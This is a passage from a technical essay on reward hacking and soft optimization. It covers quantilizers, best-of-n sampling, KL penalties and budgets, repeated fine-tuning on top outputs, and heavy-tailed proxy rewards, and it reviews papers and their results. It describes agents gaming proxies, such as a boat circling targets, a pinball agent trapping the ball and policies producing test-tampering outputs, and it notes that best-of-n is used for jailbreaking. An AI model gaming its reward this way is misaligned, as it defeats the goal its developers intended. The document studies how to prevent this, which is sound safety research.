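This benefit depends on what the agent randomizes over. In another of their examples, one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Agents that mostly maximize but sometimes act at random end up in the corrupt state almost all the time, because nearly every random action leads there. The quantilizing agent randomizes over states, so it picks the honest one half the time. Randomizing over whole policies could also fail, since there may be many ways to collect reward from the same corrupt state. Someone still has to decide what counts as a separate option, and in the general theory they do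 this by choosing the reference policy.

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The three set-ups had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, had an average true reward of 0.03 or less in all three set-ups. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, about what one would expect from picking a goal tile four times out of five. Its results varied widely between runs because each run amounts to a single random draw of a tile.

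With one goal tile, an agent following the simple rule should pick it half the time and average about 0.45. The agent in the experiment averaged 0.38, 0.13 or 0.05, depending on the threshold, although all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. So it can't have been following the rule exactly.

Everitt and colleagues also define a version of the quantilizer for environments where the agent cannot stay put. This version has to estimate the value of every fixed policy before choosing one, and they offer it for theoretical purposes only. They speculate about a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer would probably need to give up about 20% of its score to have many winning policies to choose from.

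### When drawing samples is too slow

The obvious way to build a quantilizer is to sample, which doesn't require training a network to quantilize. A developer can draw 1,000 actions from the reference policy, score them all and pick one of the top ten at random, which approximates q = 0.01. Best-of-n with n = 100 is similar.

When Taylor presented quantilizers in 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that they would go far enough. Taylor answered that sampling works if q is not too low, though scoring so many candidates could take a lot of computation. Christiano was thinking of cases where sampling is too slow and the AI has to search for a solution. If only one in a billion of the reference policy's attempts would succeed, a developer would need around a billion samples to find one, and the bound on expected harm would allow up to a billion times that of the reference policy.

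A trained quantilizer could in principle find such actions without drawing a billion samples, but it is not clear how to train one. Christiano noted that even if some suitable network would be a good quantilizer, its designers cannot directly access the objective it should satisfy, because that objective ranges over every possible harm. One possible way round this is a game between two networks, in which one chooses actions and the other bets on whether each action came from the AI or from the reference policy. If the AI makes some action far likelier than the reference policy does, a good bettor can profit from it. Christiano pointed out that the limit would then no longer hold for all harms, only for those that the second network can learn to represent.

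### Carey's three experiments

Carey avoided the search problem by starting from human demonstrations. The method ranks whole demonstrations by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and uses behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what the human did at each moment. The baselines were plain imitation, which clones all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

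| Task and demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley (901) | How far right the car is | Loses a point per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill, short of the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop forward (3,835) | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
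| Video Pinball (380) | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey tested values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each. The maximizers all got high proxy rewards and low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward in all three tasks. The theory doesn't guarantee this result for Mountain Car or Hopper. Imitating the humans also beat the maximizers, so beating them is not a demanding test. The quantilizers outperformed imitation only on Hopper at q = 0.01, although the abstract reports that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks.

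Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks with a guarantee, because it was the only one in which the hidden part could only be a loss. Yet making q smaller had no clear effect there, even on the proxy reward. Hopper had no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top-ranked demonstrations were better. That result reflects the choice of proxy and is little evidence of whether the cap protected against bad actions.

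Carey names two sources of error that a trained quantilizer has and the theoretical one does not. The network learns from a sample of demonstrations rather than from the distribution behind them, and it only approximates the distribution it is meant to copy.

Small samples hurt performance and also affect the safety bound. The top 1% amounts to 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for training a network that plays from screen images. To see the effect on safety, suppose that one demonstration in 10,000 contains a disaster and that disasters always rank first. A set of 901 demonstrations has about a 9% chance of including one. If it does, a perfect copy of the top nine repeats the disaster one time in nine. Averaged over all the sets that Carey might have collected, the risk is about 1%, as the cap allows. But a developer collects one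 set and trains one network, so the risk on each use is fixed at training. It is zero if the set contains no disaster and one in nine if it does.

Approximation is a bigger problem, because the cap concerns rare actions and training mostly corrects errors on common ones. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, a 0.1-quantilizer may raise that to one in 100,000. A network that misplaces 1% of its probability could give the disaster a chance of nearly 1%, about a thousand times over the limit, and still look like an excellent copy on any ordinary test. In tasks with many steps, small mistakes also lead the agent into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The proof that P(a) ≤ p(a)/q applies to the formula, so a network obeys the cap only to the extent that it reproduces the formula on rare events. None of Carey's comparisons measured how closely the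 networks did so.

### Related methods since 2019

Researchers who were not thinking about safety soon used much the same training procedure. Yet *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

*Decision Transformer* (2021) uses cloning of only the top-scoring fraction of recorded behaviour as a baseline, under the name percentile behaviour cloning. On one set of recordings of a simulated reaching arm, cloning everything scored 5.4 and cloning the top 10% scored 33.1. On recordings of a simulated running robot, the fraction made almost no difference, with scores of 42.9 for the top 10% and 43.1 for everything. With plentiful data, the method matched or beat more elaborate ones. With less data, discarding most of it hurt performance. *When does return-conditioned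 supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) explains this with bounds that reflect that cloning the top fraction learns only from that fraction of the samples. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), a real robot arm scored 0.72 on its hardest task after cloning the best half of its recordings and 0.82 after cloning all of them, though that gap is well within the spread of the results.

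These studies show that cloning the top fraction of the recordings can produce a capable agent. They don't test whether it limits reward hacking, because the reward used to rank the recordings was also the one the researchers wanted.

Benjamin Kolb's 2025 project plan, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, set out to run that test. Kolb proposed adding reward hacks to standard reinforcement learning environments, then training a network to behave as the reference policy does when that policy's total reward passes a threshold. In practice, this means smoothly capping the total reward and otherwise training as usual with an algorithm that rewards staying close to the reference policy.

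The plan also identifies a problem with luck. A true quantilizer ranks policies by their average results. Ranking individual runs by their outcomes is easier, but it favors lucky ones. For example, suppose a safe action always earns 9, while a gamble earns 10 one time in 100 and otherwise nothing. If the threshold is 10, every run that passes is a gamble, so an agent that imitates those runs will gamble every time and average 0.1. Carey's procedure also ranks single runs, so it has the same weakness wherever chance affects the outcome.

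Language model training has since produced something close to a quantilizer by another route. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train models on quantile rewards together with a KL penalty. Their purpose is to learn efficiently from scored outputs, but the combination has a useful side effect. Suppose that an output's quantile reward is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. These rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however extreme the raw scores are. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales, so the most that any output can gain is a factor of

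1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))).

For β = 0.1, this cap is almost exactly 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. With raw scores, the multiplier grows exponentially with the score, so the policy can put most of its probability on one badly overrated output.

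## How many samples can best-of-n draw before its choices get worse?

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, puts much the same cap on optimization pressure as a quantilizer. A larger n gives more good outputs to choose from, but also more chances to draw one that the proxy score badly overrates. The n at which choices start to get worse depends mostly on how reliable the proxy's highest scores are.

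### Two bounds

Best-of-n can return a particular output y only if it draws y at least once. The chance of that in n draws is at most n times p(y), the output's probability under the reference policy. So

P(y) ≤ n × p(y),

which is a quantilizer's cap with q = 1/n. The cost bound follows as before, so expected harm is at most n times the reference policy's.

Best-of-10 earns somewhat less proxy reward than a 0.1-quantilizer for the same guarantee, because 35% of the time all ten of its draws fall outside the top tenth of outputs. The quantilizer always picks from that top tenth.

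The cap is loose when n is large. An output with a 1 in 10,000 chance has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws. This makes best-of-n useful to attackers too. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites work that uses it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it normally refuses.

The second bound concerns KL divergence. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. If no single output is common, the reference policy's ranks spread evenly over that range, and the highest of n ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u works out at −1/n. This gives

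KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model gives two answers equally often, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1.

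The language model with three possible answers, whose odd answer has the highest proxy reward, shows both the bound and the danger.

| n | Share of odd answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 | 3.62 |
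| 1,000 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 5.91 |

The best choice is n = 4. At n = 100 the cap no longer restricts the odd answer, as with the quantilizer at q = 0.02. Both bounds are relative to the policy that supplies the samples, so they leave out any search that policy already does.

### The 2022 curves and what followed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

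Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from where it started, followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so it was a real prediction.

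Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

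Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy fails on outputs unlike its training data. They also warned that their models were too weak to game the proxy strategically, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. Today's models are far more capable, so that warning matters more now than in 2022.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

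In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study had left unclear. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of preference comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest true reward at any n grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M explained almost as much (99.0%). The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the preference labels.

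Extra data helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the data. But the theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and the experiments selected among samples without training a policy.

### Why a large n finds the proxy's mistakes

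*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline with two quantities. One is the proxy's typical error ε, which is its root mean squared error on the reference policy's ordinary outputs. The other is coverage, or how likely the reference policy already is to produce the good outputs. Coverage is measured against a better policy, called the target. Each output's probability under the target is divided by its probability under the reference policy, and C is the average of this ratio over the target's outputs. A low C means good coverage. In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives the good answer 49% of the time, so a target that always gives it has C = 1/0.49, or about 2. If the only good answer had a one-in-a-million chance, C would be a million.

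For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of the target's true reward by at most about

C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good output. The second term grows because best-of-n can make the outputs that the proxy gets wrong up to n times more likely. This cap limits the average error on the chosen outputs to at most ε√n.

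Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any n and any small ε, there are cases where the loss is about that large. For example, a proxy could be exactly right except on one output in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. Its typical error is only 0.01, so it would look excellent on an ordinary test. Best-of-10 returns the worthless output 0.1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. The theorem doesn't imply that every proxy fails like this, but developers can't rule it out by measuring typical error on ordinary outputs, which is what they usually measure.

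In the worst cases, best-of-n loses about ε^(2/3) even with the ideal n, whereas the best possible method loses about ε when coverage is good. For ε = 0.001, those losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n does worse because n has to be large to find good outputs but small to limit the damage from errors.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws n outputs and uses their scores to work out a cutoff. Outputs below the cutoff get a weight of zero, and the others get

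weight = (proxy reward − cutoff)/β,

with the cutoff placed so that the weights average 1. The method then goes through samples in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts. The result is close to a policy that multiplies each output's reference probability by its weight. No weight can be much larger than the range of the rewards divided by β, so β sets the cap. Beyond a certain point, drawing more samples only brings the result closer to that policy.

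In the three-answer example, β = 0.07 leads to the odd answer about 4% of the time and an average true reward of 0.88, however large n becomes. Best-of-n does worse than this at every n. But β = 0.001 leads to the odd answer 42% of the time, so developers still have to choose β well, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which they may not know.

The experiments covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). With Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 samples per question, the results depended heavily on the reward model. On GSM8K, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample with the smallest reward model, OASST, and 12.1% more accurate with a better one. Pessimism changed the loss with OASST to a 0.9% gain but made no real difference with the better reward model. Pessimism had the higher average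 in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n can still hack the reward even when success is measured by how often a method's outputs beat a rival's. It offers a variant that provably avoids reward hacking, with the caveat that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

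### Where the peak lies

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. In the three-answer example, the threshold is n = 4.

Their main theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes as n grows. The true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking by their definition.

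Khalaf and colleagues state that average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true reward. That is too general. Suppose that 90% of outputs are ordinary (with a true reward of 0.5), almost 10% are good (0.9), 1 in 10,000 is worthless (0) and 1 in 100 million is excellent (1), and that the proxy ranks them in that order, from lowest to highest. Average true reward is then about 0.89 at n = 100, close to 0 at n = 100,000 and close to 1 at n = 1 billion, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the result holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may often be a fair assumption, but a developer who has found one peak can't be sure that it is the only turning point.

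HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding the threshold, needs both proxy and true scores for a sample of outputs. They suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but more expensive judge. This is reasonable when such a judge exists, though the judge's errors then limit how accurate the threshold can be.

They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one sample plus a random number of extra samples from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It can make any output at most μ + 1 times as likely, so the cap is the average number of samples, just as it is n for best-of-n. When the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy is almost identical to the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. For the same proxy reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. A developer could therefore test different penalty strengths by sampling, without a training run for each. Best-of-Poisson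 does not prevent hacking by itself, and its true reward rises and falls much as it does with best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, another small model, and deliberately made the proxy wrong about the top-scoring ones. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which favours high scorers among the n samples but doesn't always take the highest. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. In a second experiment, they trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs and didn't deliberately damage them. Some of these still showed the same rise and fall.

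### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a proxy reward model fails mainly on responses unlike its training data, a developer could lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this by training a second, smaller network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy reward and picks the response with the highest remaining score.

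The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The second network was trained only on GSM8K questions.

| Task | Reward model alone: best n, then n = 512 | Penalty alone: best n, then n = 512 | Both: best n, then n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
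| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty clearly helps, and helps a great deal at n = 512, but it doesn't completely remove the decline, even on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily with n. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. I take this as a sign of how bad the reward model was on those tasks, and it means a developer has to know when to stop trusting the reward model.

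In one of their examples, the model was asked how much more laundry one person does than another. It wrote a long, orderly answer with an arithmetic error halfway through and didn't follow the required format. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but adding the penalty moved it down to 996th.

Versions of the second network that predicted the reward model's features more accurately were generally worse at spotting strange responses, because they predicted the features of those responses well too. At the same penalty strength and n = 512, predicting random features instead scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for the main method. The penalty is also a learned score, so a large enough search could find wrong responses that look familiar.

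### When each round trains on the winners

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation as ordinary sampling. Developers can avoid this by training the model to produce in one try what best-of-n would have picked. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 learned from best-of-n outputs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this training makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the starting policy. An exact copy of best-of-n would also keep its cap, so no output would be more than n times as likely as under the starting policy. A real network only approximates best-of-n, and it has the same trouble with rare outputs as a trained quantilizer.

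The natural way to get further is to repeat the process. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs and uses a moving average of the model as the reference, so the cap applies to a reference that changes during training. *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up this kind of repeated training.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the top tenth of its outputs, as scored by a proxy, and repeats this ten times with the same proxy. Suppose also that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution it was trained on. The first round makes every output in the top tenth ten times as likely. The second keeps the top tenth of those, which is the top 1% of the original distribution. After ten rounds, only the top 10⁻¹⁰ of the original distribution remains, and each of those outputs is ten billion times as likely as it was originally. Although the KL divergence between each model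 and the one before it is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the last model is 23 nats from the original.

Best-of-n compounds in the same way, because picking the highest of n outputs that were each the highest of n is the same as picking the highest of n². Ten rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-10,000,000,000, or about 22 nats. Even best-of-2, the weakest selection possible, amounts to strong selection after enough rounds. In the three-answer example, it reaches the peak after two rounds, gives the odd answer almost half the time after five, and gives it almost every time after ten.

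Suppose the highest-scoring output is a disaster with a 1 in 10 billion chance under the original model. Repeatedly selecting the top tenth of outputs raises that chance to only 1 in 1,000 after seven rounds, but makes the disaster certain after ten. Comparing each model with the previous one would show the same tenfold increase every time, so the developer needs to measure the distance from the original model.

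Exact copying is an idealization. A round that draws 1,000 outputs will almost never include a one-in-ten-billion output, so a real network can only reach such outputs by generalizing from the winners it has seen, and it may never do so. But it may also make some rare outputs more than ten times as likely in a single round, since nothing in the training enforces the tenfold cap. Cost is also no longer a safeguard, because few developers would draw ten billion samples for one answer, but ten rounds of fine-tuning are affordable.

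Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a gentler kind of selection also compounds. In each round, someone picks one of K outputs at random, with higher-reward outputs more likely to be picked. A round can make an output at most K times likelier, yet the model still converges on the highest-reward outputs if it copies the distribution of picks exactly. When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as training once with a KL penalty whose coefficient is 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening that penalty.

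They also show how to stop the drift, by mixing the selected outputs with data from the original distribution in every round. If the selected outputs make up a share s of the training data, and s is less than 1/K, the divergence from the original never exceeds

ln((1 − s)/(1 − sK)).

If each choice is among K = 4 outputs and s = 20% of the data is selected this way, the limit is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, after any number of rounds. By the same reasoning, the probability ratio is at most 4. This limit requires most of the data to come from the original distribution. With a choice among ten outputs, less than a tenth of the data could be selected.

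Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds with a model that generates small images in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using a separate classifier's output as the reward. When they rewarded images that looked like planes, the model came to produce almost only planes. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the balance between classes still drifted further every round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off.

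All this assumes that the proxy stays the same. If people label fresh outputs after each round and developers train a new reward model on the labels, the odd answer in the three-answer example would start to lose its high score as it became common enough for labellers to see. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd × log k to the final gold score, provided that α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to d. They derived this from their curves and did not test it.

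## What does a limit on KL divergence rule out?

Best-of-n sampling can make any output at most n times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap like this, so developers usually limit the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Because KL divergence is an average, limiting it constrains rare events much less than ordinary behaviour.

### Penalties and budgets

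In training from human feedback, as Wang and colleagues write it, the policy maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The ideal policy for this objective has a simple form. Let π₀(y) be the reference probability of output y, and r(y) its proxy reward. Then

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns its value for any policy π into

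β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Under π*, raising an output's reward by β multiplies its probability relative to the other outputs by e (about 2.7).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that under a hard budget of b nats, the best policy is still the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), but the budget determines β.

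The difference between a KL penalty and a KL budget matters when the proxy reward is more wrong than its designers expected. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy and gets a proxy reward of 1, while everything else gets 0. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the exploit 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.067 it does so about 75% of the time, and at β = 0.05 almost always. If the exploit's reward were 1.5 instead of 1, the optimal policy would use it 77% of the time even at β = 0.1. A large enough error in the proxy reward can therefore outweigh a penalty. A budget limits the total divergence however large the error is, but it doesn't restrict which behaviors change within that limit. In practice, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, so a penalty can work partly like a budget.

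### How one rare event can use up a budget

Let E be any set of outputs, such as all those that tamper with a test. Call its probability p under the reference policy and a under the new one. Recording only whether an output falls in E can't increase the divergence, so a budget of b nats requires

b ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≥ a ln(1/p) − ln 2.

The last step drops a term that is never negative and replaces a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) with its lowest possible value, −ln 2. Rearranging gives

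a ≤ (b + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For p = one in a million and b = 10, this limit is 77%, and solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = e⁻¹⁰, so it can make E at most about 22,000 times more likely, for a probability of at most 2.2%. Best-of-60,000 also has a divergence of about 10 nats, and it returns something from E at most 5.8% of the time.

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest chance of E under a KL budget | Highest chance of E under a quantilizer |
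|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% |

The policy that reaches 76% makes the outputs in E about 760,000 times likelier and everything else about a quarter as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 13.5 and −1.4. Their average, weighted by how often the policy produces each kind of output, is 10, which is the entire KL limit. A probability-ratio cap forbids such a large increase for the outputs in E because it applies to each output separately.

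Making E rarer under the reference policy lowers the KL limit much less than the quantilizer's. If E has a one-in-a-billion chance under that policy, the quantilizer's limit falls a thousandfold to 0.0022%, but the KL budget still allows 52%. For a budget of 10 nats to keep E below 1%, E's probability under the reference policy would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A general type of misbehaviour is rarely that unlikely, though one particular page of gibberish may be.

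Research on copyright has run into the same problem in trying to keep a model from reproducing a protected work much more often than a "safe" model trained without that work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves that a KL limit of k bits gives roughly a ratio cap of 2ᵏ, but only if the log-ratio between the two models is nearly the same for almost everything the model outputs. Even then, the bound has an extra term for the outputs where the log-ratio differs. A quantilizer meets this condition perfectly, but the policy that uses its whole KL allowance to make E more likely is far from meeting it.

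*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) therefore uses the largest log-ratio instead of the average, though it proves that a model can satisfy this stricter limit and still enable verbatim copying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) mostly keeps the average, on the grounds that infringement depends on substantial similarity and not on one likely token. Using the average is reasonable for copyright, but much worse when a single action can do great harm.

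Rare exploits are also hard to find before training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with one good output and K bad ones that a proxy overrates. Suppose K is 100 and the bad outputs have a combined probability of one in a million. By the paper's theorem, if experts label 70 million outputs from the original model, there is at least a 95% chance that about a dozen bad outputs remain unlabelled. Training can then concentrate on those. If the experts instead label outputs from a distribution built around the model that training on the proxy would produce, about 1,500 labels are enough to find every bad output with 95% probability. This assumes that the proxy is not too far from the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

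### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no cost

A rare event can use up a KL budget even when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the problem can be worse when rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e⁻ᵏᵗ for every k above zero. Wealth and financial returns are often heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

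Their construction picks a high score t and raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, because those outputs all score more than t. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/(reference chance of exceeding t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

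For example, suppose that proxy rewards start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, so the average is 1.5. An output has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 1,000. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Making outputs that score above a million more likely can give the same increase with 0.0003 nats. If the rewards followed a bell curve, 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most about half a standard deviation.

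A ratio cap doesn't have this problem. The cap that corresponds to 0.15 nats lets no output become more than 1.16 times as likely, so the average proxy reward can't exceed 1.75.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean a failure to improve, which need not be a disaster. The policy in the example behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, so its true reward may barely change while its proxy reward rises sharply. But if the outputs scoring above 1,000 are harmful, the policy produces them ten million times as often as the reference policy does.

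With a fixed penalty, the formula for the ideal policy also fails if the reward is heavy-tailed. Z becomes infinite for every β, so there is no best policy and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues expect a different failure with a budget. Suppose an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks use more of the budget, so the AI has to use less of it elsewhere. Once the proxy reward is large, hacking less often would lower it a lot and giving up quality would lower it only a little, so they think true reward will probably end up near where it started.

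One remedy is to limit the reward, for example by using a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, which cannot produce a heavy tail. The ideal policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so hacks make up the same share of passing outputs as they did under the reference policy. That share is small on easy problems, where honest solutions far outnumber hacks, but large on problems where the reference policy finds hacks more easily than solutions.

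Limiting the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards, if clipped, would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses.

### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama 2's text each looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

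Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its probability under Llama was only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of over 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. So a KL limit rules out this kind of attack. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are old.

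Newer measurements are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense. With a KL penalty, the attack produced rewards with a noticeably heavier upper tail than a bell curve's. The reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. This suggests that training can create a heavy tail that ordinary samples don't show.

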